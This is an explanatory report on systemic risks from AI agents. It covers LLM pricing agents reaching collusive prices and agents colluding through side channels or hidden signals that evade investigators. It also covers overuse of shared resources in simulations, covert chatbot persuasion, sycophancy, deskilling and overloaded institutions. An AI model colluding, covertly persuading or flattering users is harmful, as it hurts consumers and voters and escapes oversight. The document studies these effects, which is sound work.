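Suppose two sellers each earn 15 a week when both charge a high price and 10 when both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts while its rival keeps the high price earns 22 that week, but both then charge the competitive price permanently. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to next week's profit compared with this week's. At δ = 0.9, £100 next week counts as £90 now.

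Keeping the high price: 15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15 / (1 − δ)

Undercutting: 22 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 22 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

The high price is stable if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 15 ≥ 22 − 12δ, so δ must be at least 7/12, or about 0.58. In general:

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

Both sellers must meet this condition, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement.

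Faster repricing makes the condition easier to meet, because an undercutter earns its extra profit for less time before the rival responds. Suppose the sellers give next year's profit half the weight of this year's. If they can change prices only once a year, δ is 0.5 and undercutting pays. With monthly repricing δ rises to 0.94, and with daily repricing to 0.998. The threshold stays at 0.58, because all three profits shrink in proportion to the length of the period.

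The rival also has to notice the price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to a rival that detects undercutting with probability ρ. With the same profits, the threshold is 7 / (7 + 5ρ), which is 0.58 when detection is certain, 0.74 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.93 when ρ is 0.1. Rules meant to help consumers can make detection easier. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that Germany, France and Spain require petrol stations to disclose their prices, which helps drivers find cheap fuel but also lets pricing software watch every rival.

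### From learning algorithms to language models

The condition shows when high prices can last, but not whether agents will reach them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) tested this with Q-learning algorithms, which estimate the long-run value of each price by trial and error. The algorithms consistently learned to charge high prices without communicating. They punished a price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to cooperation.

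Few firms may want to use Q-learning, because it needs a long and costly training period and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models are ready to use immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

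Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices exceeded the competitive level with both. The set that repeatedly stressed profit led to near-monopoly profits, while the set that mentioned that lower prices sell more led to lower prices. A few of the agents' notes contained warnings against price wars, though fewer than 1% of the sentences in their plans mentioned one. To test whether such warnings affected prices, the researchers reset the market to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices. The main results also held with GPT-5.2.

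*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the cheapest current models from four developers in a market with four sellers, where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured when all four used the same model.

| Model | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
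| Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT | −15% | 2.62 |

The GPT result is the worst for customers, even though the sellers gained nothing from it. Their prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying. An authority that looked only for unusual profits would miss this market.

Lee's results also fit the theory less well than the high prices suggest. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini agents cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Their prices stayed high mainly because the agents seldom undercut each other, not because they reliably punished undercutting. An owner who noticed this could profit by using a more aggressive agent. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek agents tended to price slightly below the others and earned the most.

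### Margins at German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market predates language-model agents and comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

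Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, put the average increase in margins at roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where every station adopted the software than where none did. The percentage effect on pump prices is much smaller. If a station makes 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.50, a 40% increase in its margin adds 4 cents, or less than 3% of the price.

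No public list showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. They classified about 20% of stations as adopters. To separate the software's effect from other differences between stations, they used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it.

If margins had risen because of better pricing, such as charging more at busy times, rather than collusion, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Once every station in a market had adopted pricing software, the stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. Such immediate responses make undercutting unprofitable. This is strong indirect evidence of softer competition, although it does not show whether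 the stations used the same software.

### Do simulations overstate the risk?

Sceptics argue that laboratory markets make collusion too easy because the sellers are often identical, demand is stable and no new competitor enters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that most standard learning algorithms ended near competitive prices when the cheapest seller won every customer. Where neither seller's algorithm used its rival's prices, reaching those prices took a median of about 600,000 rounds, which is more than a year at one price change per minute.

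Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion survives differences between sellers. Two patient agents based on a DeepSeek model set prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had no access to its rival's past prices. Pairing models of different sizes lowered it only to 21%. With more sellers, the reported figures were 36% for three, 11% for four and 3% for five.

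The figures for four and five sellers understate how far prices exceeded the competitive level, because Keppo and colleagues compare all prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers in the same standard market, so the four sellers' average price of 1.63 was about 23% too high, not 11%. The same formula gives about 1.31 for five sellers, whose lowest final price averaged 1.51, or 15% too high. The number of competitors still matters, since five sellers did not settle on a stable price, but these results do not show that five are enough to restore competition.

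Using different models does not reliably prevent collusion either. In Lee's experiments, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive on average than single-model markets. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, more than either model achieved in single-model markets. When each of the four sellers used a different model, the figure fell to 2%. Using the same model could still help sellers coordinate, a possibility that *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses in theory.

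Bichler and colleagues also found some evidence against the sceptics. When language-model agents saw a round-by-round record of both sellers' recent prices, they kept prices high even where the cheaper seller took all the customers. Agents that received only summaries of their own results, and updated their prices less often, moved towards competitive prices.

As sceptics argue, a percentage from a simulation cannot predict the overcharge in a real market. But the German evidence makes it hard to dismiss the risk of collusion where a few sellers can see each other's prices and change their own quickly. Laboratory tests may understate the risk in one respect, since they usually prevent agents from communicating. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Agents could also coordinate through signals hidden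 in ordinary messages, which would be harder for investigators to detect.

### Why competition law struggles when nobody agreed

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices as such. Two gas station owners who agree on a price over the phone break the law, but two who watch each other's signs and independently decide not to cut prices generally do not. Courts look for communication because high prices can have innocent causes, such as rising costs. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm's independent decision to adopt pricing software would not break the law in most jurisdictions.

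A seller that uses a language model to set prices may not intend to collude either. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and the answer was no. A seller could accept that answer in good faith and still end up charging collusive prices. Fish and colleagues also quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning pressures firms to understand their pricing tools, but it does not make tacit collusion illegal.

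Blaming the agent that first raised the price could also be unfair. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents opened with the highest prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced just below them.

### RealPage and the state laws

The case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, was easier to bring because the landlords shared a service. The US Justice Department and several states alleged that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords to align their prices. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier.

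According to Rico (2025), RealPage agreed in November 2025 to settle without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported court approval on 18 May 2026. RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data to recommend rents and training its models on data from active leases. ProPublica reports that it must also remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' prices, under the supervision of a court-appointed monitor. Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026) reports that a judge approved a separate settlement with the landlord Greystar in March.

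Observers on opposite sides expect the RealPage settlement to change little. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, tells landlords that they can continue "mostly with business as usual". A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* calls the deal a "green light" for algorithmic price-fixing. The settlement's ban on sharing confidential data could still make undercutting harder to detect. The ban will have less effect where landlords advertise their rents, because software can collect those prices from public listings.

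New York and California have passed broader laws. New York's law, effective 15 December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords, even if the data are public. RealPage sued to block it in November 2025. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers shared pricing algorithms in all industries, but a violation still requires either a conspiracy or pressure on someone to adopt a recommended price. The law makes lawsuits easier to start, because the complaint no longer has to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

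Both laws target tools that competitors share. They would probably not cover two landlords whose separate agents watch each other's advertised rents. It is less clear whether two agents built on the same foundation model would count as a shared tool.

### Testing and restraining pricing agents

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software before firms use it. For example, a tester could simulate a rival's price cut and see whether the software retaliates to restore high prices. This test would miss agents like those in Lee's study, which kept prices high with little retaliation, so testers would also have to check what price the agents settle on when they compete with each other.

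Testers also need to examine the complete system, rather than the model and its instructions separately, because Bichler and colleagues found that the information an agent receives can determine whether prices stay high. Hiding rivals' prices from the agent is a possible remedy, but the agent's owner has little reason to give up useful information that also raises profits.

Evidence on whether telling agents not to collude works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to such an instruction. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested one in a simulated market where firms chose how much to produce. Lee reports that the instruction alone did not reduce collusion in that market, but external enforcement did.

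### How agents use up a common resource

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether language-model agents can preserve a common resource. The agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to take from a stock of at most 100 units, and whatever remains doubles, up to that limit. The resource collapses if the stock falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds.

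If five agents share a full stock of 100 units and take 10 each, the remaining 50 doubles back to 100. Over 12 rounds they could harvest at least 600 units. If each takes 20 in the first round, that leaves nothing to regrow, and they get 100 units in total.

Each agent is tempted to take too much because the whole group shares the resulting loss. If one agent takes 11 units instead of 10, the stock recovers only to 98, and the group must take two units fewer in the next round to restore it. Split equally, that reduction is 0.4 units per agent. The agent that took the extra unit still gains 0.6 units, but the five agents together lose one.

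In the original tests, only a small fraction of models preserved the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, so better models may not solve the problem. A model that calculates well may also be better at working out that it gains by taking an extra unit.

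Later tests let the agents govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could propose rules and vote on them, and the software enforced the result. When fish were abundant, this raised the group's survival rate by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five, however they shared the fish. There is still little evidence on newer models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, used models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

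### Quotas, prices and sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that people had managed successfully for generations. She found that users can often devise their own rules and monitoring, without private ownership or control by a central government. The same three options exist when agents share a digital resource. Suppose a free public map server can answer a million requests a day, but 100 companies each run agents that would send it 20,000, for a total of two million.

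A quota would allow each company 10,000 requests. It is simple and protects the server directly, but a company could register its agents under ten names and get ten times its share. A fixed quota also works badly when the resource changes. In GovSim, a catch of 50 is safe when the stock is 100. If disease cuts the stock to 60, the same catch leaves 10, which grows to 20, and the next catch takes all of it.

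If the operator charged for each request, companies would decide which requests were worth paying for. The operator could raise the price until demand fell to a million requests. The server's capacity would then go to the companies willing to pay most, even if others needed it more. For example, a charity's agent might stop sending requests while an advertising company's agent continued. The operator would also need a reliable way to bill each agent's owner.

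Sanctions enforce either system. In the GovSim example, an agent gains 0.6 units by exceeding the limit by one unit. If monitors catch one violation in five, the fine has to exceed three units to make cheating unprofitable. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements often began with mild penalties and increased them for repeat offenders, which allows for honest mistakes. But sanctions on agents need to reach their owners, because an owner may care little about a warning and a banned agent can return under a new name.

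Ostrom's cases involved people who knew one another and expected to keep using the same resource. An organisation that runs a shared platform can reproduce some of these conditions by controlling who joins. In what Reid and colleagues call open environments, nobody controls who joins.

Making agents more cooperative in general is not a safe solution. The restraint that preserves a fishery could also keep petrol prices high. An agent would have to recognise whether its cooperation helps or harms people outside the group.

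### Applying the manageability tests

| Test | Collusion through a shared pricing service | Collusion between separate agents | Overuse of a shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone see it? | Yes, if investigators obtain the contracts and data | High prices are visible, but their cause is hard to prove | Yes, if someone measures the resource |
| Can someone act? | Courts and competition authorities | The owners can, but they profit from it, and the law may not apply | Whoever controls access, if anyone does |
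| Does the control act in time? | Slowly, since cases take years | Unlikely without testing before use | Only if limits apply before the resource runs low |
| Can the damage be undone? | Partly, through damages | Rarely, because nobody may owe compensation | A server can recover quickly, but a fishery may not |
| Has the control been shown to work? | The RealPage terms are too recent to judge | Only in simulations, with mixed results | Yes among people, but only in a few simulations with agents |

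Collusion between separate agents is the hardest of these risks to manage, but better information would make it easier to detect. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities survey which petrol stations use pricing software and who supplies it. An authority could then compare margins in areas where all, some or none of the stations use the software, and check whether margins rise more where stations share a supplier.

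## What happens to users when millions rely on the same few systems

Pricing agents can serve their owners well and still harm everyone else. Similarly, AI advice that improves each person's decision can leave its users worse off as a group. ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026).

Some harms are the sum of many individual harms, as when a chatbot gives a million people bad advice about their pensions. Others arise only because many people rely on the same source. Suppose 1,000 research teams ask the same assistant what to study next, and all get the same sensible suggestion. If they all follow it, nobody explores the alternatives, even though no team received bad advice. Hacker and colleagues would call this a collective harm.

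Reliance on a few systems could make people's opinions and choices more alike, weaken their skills, or expose them all to the same persuasion or flattery.

### How many independent opinions a group has

Averaging many people's estimates cancels out much of their independent error. Shared errors remain, just as losses from a common shock do. If each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has variance

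σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.2, m is 1,000 / 200.8, or about five. Adding more people barely increases m, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five.

Suppose 1,000 investors each estimate the value of a share, with a typical error of £20. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by about 63p. The investors then all start using the same AI adviser, which halves each investor's typical error to £10 but gives their errors a correlation of 0.2. The average is now typically wrong by about £4.50, roughly seven times as much as before, even though the individual estimates are more accurate.

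The formula assumes a simple average, equally accurate people and the same correlation between every pair. It also assumes that errors average zero, so it misses a bias that pushes all estimates £5 too high. If half the investors used a second adviser whose errors were unrelated to the first's, the group would be as accurate as about ten independent judges instead of five. The correlation must be between people's errors rather than their opinions, because agreement does no harm when everyone is right. The value of 0.2 is illustrative and was not measured in AI users.

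### Similar answers and similar ideas

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity in meaning of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, scored 0.1 to 0.2.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because any two answers to the same request share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the finding holds under the stricter test.

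It is still unknown whether models give less varied answers than people do. About 80% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models compared time to a river, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Similar outputs affect people's work only if people adopt them. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested this with a preregistered experiment on native and non-native English speakers. Some wrote metaphors without help, some received ideas from an AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and let the AI help explain it. The researchers then measured how closely each metaphor resembled the others in its group.

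| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI helped explain writers' own ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Higher numbers mean less variety. AI-supplied ideas made the metaphors clearly more alike. AI help with the explanations made no significant difference to the metaphors, but the explanations became more similar in style.

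Independent raters gave the writers higher creativity scores when the AI had supplied the ideas. A writer who wants to win a competition therefore has a reason to use the AI's ideas, even though the entries as a whole become less varied. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Doshi and Hauser found the same trade-off in short stories in 2024. These experiments measure what people wrote with AI, not whether they think more alike afterwards.

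### Skills after the AI is taken away

A short period of AI help can worsen people's unaided performance immediately afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants practised fractions either alone or with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. Those who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, while the others solved 77%. The session took about 15 minutes, and the researchers did not test anyone weeks later.

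How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, although the groups had scored about equally on an earlier test. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), making help easier to get led people to request more of it, and those who requested help did worse once it was no longer available.

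The evidence on experienced professionals is more mixed. The best-known study followed 19 doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The odds of detection were still 31% lower after adjusting for patients' age and sex, according to HMP Global Learning Network. But the study was not randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports objections that the patient groups differed and that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

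A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
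| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance had changed significantly. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28.3% to about 23% would be within the margin of error.

AI can also improve care while it is available. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Withholding such a tool to protect doctors' skills would mean missing more cancers.

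Skill loss becomes a collective problem when many people need the skill at the same time. Suppose a region performs 1,000 colonoscopies a week and the AI fails for a week. If the Polish figures reflect a real loss of skill, doctors would detect adenomas in 60 fewer patients that week than before they started using AI. If every hospital relied on the same AI, doctors from elsewhere could not make up the difference.

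### Political persuasion

AI is good at changing people's minds in controlled trials. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

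Tailoring arguments to the user added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This may be bad news, because someone who wants to influence millions of people would not need personal data about them.

These trials measure the effect of a persuasive conversation, but such conversations may be rare in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 US voters use a chatbot for four weeks and then divided them at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them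 then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

| Treatment | Change in opinion, in standard deviations | Change in support for a specific proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The researchers measured the second effect immediately after the conversation. If it faded as in the British trial, about 0.14 would remain after a month, still four times the effect of hidden persuasion.

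Hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. A company that controls both a chatbot and its users' news could prompt such conversations from the start. The trial is therefore more reassuring about hidden instructions alone than about a whole platform designed to persuade.

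A small effect could still decide a close election. If 10 million voters used the chatbot and it pushed them all in the same direction, a shift of one percentage point would change 100,000 votes. But the margin of error runs from 160,000 votes in the opposite direction to 370,000 in the intended one, so the trial does not show that the chatbot would change any votes.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and support what they already think. Many researchers expect it to push people with opposing views further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, or after talking to an ordinary AI or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

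The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it compared with no AI. On decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary AI also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Users apparently learned from the facts in the advice and discounted some of the flattery.

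People made these decisions right after one conversation, and flattery may do more harm in personal matters. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who discussed a past quarrel with a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose AI challenged them. That comparison does not show whether the sycophantic AI was worse than no AI.

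A narrower gap can mean that people learned the same facts or that they deferred to the same source, so it is not always an improvement. The gain in accuracy suggests that learning played a part, but this check doesn't work for decisions that depend on personal values, because they have no correct answer.

### What holds for whole populations

None of these studies demonstrates an effect on a whole population. The metaphor experiment comes closest on similarity because it measured variety in groups, but the researchers assembled those groups. The colonoscopy studies followed doctors at work, but one included only 19 doctors and the other only 13. Velez and colleagues studied fairly natural use, but paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

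Multiplying an individual effect by the number of users assumes that nobody else reacts. People who change their minds may persuade their friends, which would increase the effect. Others may notice the manipulation and object. In May 2025, for example, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, which was too conspicuous to stay hidden. A stronger test would introduce a feature in some regions before others and compare whole regions.

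### Varied outputs and less flattery

Developers can make answers more varied by changing a model's instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether quality suffered. Variety is also useful only when a question has several acceptable answers, and not when everyone should get the same answer, as with the safe dose of a medicine.

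Asking people to think of their own ideas before consulting an AI has better support, because it preserved variety in the metaphor experiment. Schools and employers could require this, but individual writers may not choose it if AI-supplied ideas earn them higher marks.

Training models to flatter less would probably help users who want honest criticism, but it could also make people's choices more alike. In the experiment on decisions, users with opposite leanings ended up closer together when the AI was less sycophantic. If they all followed the same mistaken advice, their errors would become more correlated. A developer that reduces flattery should also check how similar its users' decisions become.

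### Practice, disclosure and audits

AI systems can leave more of the work to the user. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted AI help worsened students' later results without AI, but a tutor that guided them through the problems largely removed the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on how they were using an AI led them to delegate fewer answers to it and helped preserve learning, although they did no better afterwards than people who had practised without AI.

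Disclosure is a weak defence against persuasion. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labelling arguments as AI-generated can reduce their effect but does not remove it. According to Nature Asia (2025), after a brief chat with an AI, voters in a three-country study moved towards the candidate they had liked less, even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them. Disclosure may still help the public hold a company to account.

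Audits could find hidden persuasion that users miss. In the eight-week trial, basic income came up in only two or three conversations per participant on average. If a user had 80 conversations in that time, about 3% would mention it. An auditor who read 20 of the 80 would find no mention about half the time, and a single mention would look harmless. An auditor with 1,000 conversations from many users would find about 30 mentions and could check whether they all leaned the same way. Such an audit would require data from the platform and protection for users' privacy.

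### Why consent and single-model tests miss collective effects

Users can accept a risk to their own judgement, but they cannot consent for the people who lose the benefit of their independent opinions or who live under a government elected by voters an AI persuaded. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* cites the argument that subtle political manipulation could change an election without violating any individual's rights. Consent also doesn't prevent writing from becoming less varied, because each writer benefits from using the AI's idea and one writer's choice barely affects overall variety.

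Testing models one at a time has a similar limitation. An evaluator might find that each of five models answers a request well without noticing that all five give the same answer. Such tests also cannot show what users can do once they no longer have the AI, or how often a persuasive conversation would happen in normal use. Answering those questions requires comparisons between models and between groups of people.

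### Applying the manageability tests

| Test | Similar ideas and choices | Loss of skill | Persuasion and flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone see it? | Only by comparing many people's work | Yes, by testing people without AI | Open attempts are visible, but hidden ones require platform data |
| Can someone act? | Developers, schools and employers, for their own users | Employers, schools and professional bodies | Developers and platforms, which may be the source of the problem |
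| Does the control act in time? | Yes, if people form their own ideas first | Yes, if practice continues while the AI is working | Only if auditors check before a vote or decision |
| Can the damage be undone? | Probably, while some people still think differently | Often through practice, but not for patients harmed meanwhile | Opinions may drift back, but an election result usually stands |
| Has the control been shown to work? | In one experiment on writing, with mixed results for prompts | In short experiments, mostly outside workplaces | Labels leave much of the effect, and evidence on audits is thin |

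Similarity is the hardest of the three to manage, because it produces no obvious victim and each user may be satisfied. Loss of skill is easier, since an employer can measure it by having staff do some work without AI, but this takes a large sample. A hospital group would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies before introducing the AI and another 800 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors in the Norwegian trial aimed for at least 100 each per phase, so one doctor's results would probably not reveal the loss.

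## What happens to institutions that receive or delegate work to AI at scale

Courts, journals, employers and public agencies depend on people to read submissions and decide what to do about them. AI can undermine these institutions by making submissions quick to produce while review stays slow, which overloads staff. It can also displace staff as an institution hands its judgements to AI one at a time, until staff can no longer check or reverse them.

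Overload can lead to displacement, because an agency with a long backlog has a strong reason to let AI decide the simpler cases. The two problems still need different controls. Reducing submissions relieves an overloaded office but does little for one whose trained assessors have already left.

### Why a backlog appears suddenly

Suppose an office can decide 100 cases a day. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, the simplest mathematical model of a queue gives the average time from arrival to decision, in working days:

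Average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals per day | Average time, with an eight-hour day | Average number of undecided cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 minutes | 1.5 |
| 80 | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 95 | 96 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 8 hours | 99 |
| 100 | No stable average | Grows without limit |

An increase from 80 to 95 arrivals a day, or 19%, quadruples the time a case spends in the office. Another four cases a day multiply that longer time by five. This happens because staff cannot save the spare time of a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. At 100 arrivals the office has just enough capacity on average, but it never recovers the time it loses when no case is waiting.

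At 110 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by ten cases daily and reaches about 1,000 after 100 days. Even if arrivals then fall back to 80 a day, the office needs another 50 days to clear it.

Real offices can work overtime or skip steps, so these times are not forecasts. But managers may get little warning, because in the model the rise from 60 to 80 arrivals adds only 12 minutes, which may go unnoticed. Worthless submissions count in full because someone has to read them before rejecting them.

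### Where submissions have outgrown review

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Much of that growth came from the field's popularity, and AI-written papers explain only part of it. Reviewers also use AI. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large conference, were written entirely by AI.

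The New York Times reported in June 2025 that job applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. Public consultations were vulnerable to mass fake submissions even before language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 US proposal about internet regulation were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student submitted with simple software. Language models can word every comment differently, which removes one of the few remaining signs of such a campaign.

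In courts, the problem so far is the work of checking filings more than the number of them. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public list of cases involving material invented by AI had passed 500 by the end of 2025. Specialised software does not remove the need to check. Hacker and colleagues cite tests in which two legal research tools gave false information in 17% and 33% of answers, although newer versions may do better.

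Software teams report similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers and found that 77.8% had more proposed changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Offices that deal with the public may face this pressure next, since Reid and colleagues note that a growing share of requests to customer-service systems comes from AI agents acting for consumers.

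### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 a security emergency tested how fast institutions can respond to flaws that researchers find with AI. About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP, and a small group of volunteers and paid developers handles its security. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. In the first, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data that PHP later treated as valid. The second could make PHP reuse memory left over from an earlier request. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

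A developer had noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024. Nobody had a working attack, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing software. The security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on a repair, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources.

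On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit under an OpenAI programme. It reported a working attack 12 days later, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The repair became the top priority, but releasing it took another 71 days, partly because of how PHP is distributed. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the PHP project publishes only source code. Debian, Red Hat and other distributors turn it into the packages people install, and each needed time to prepare.

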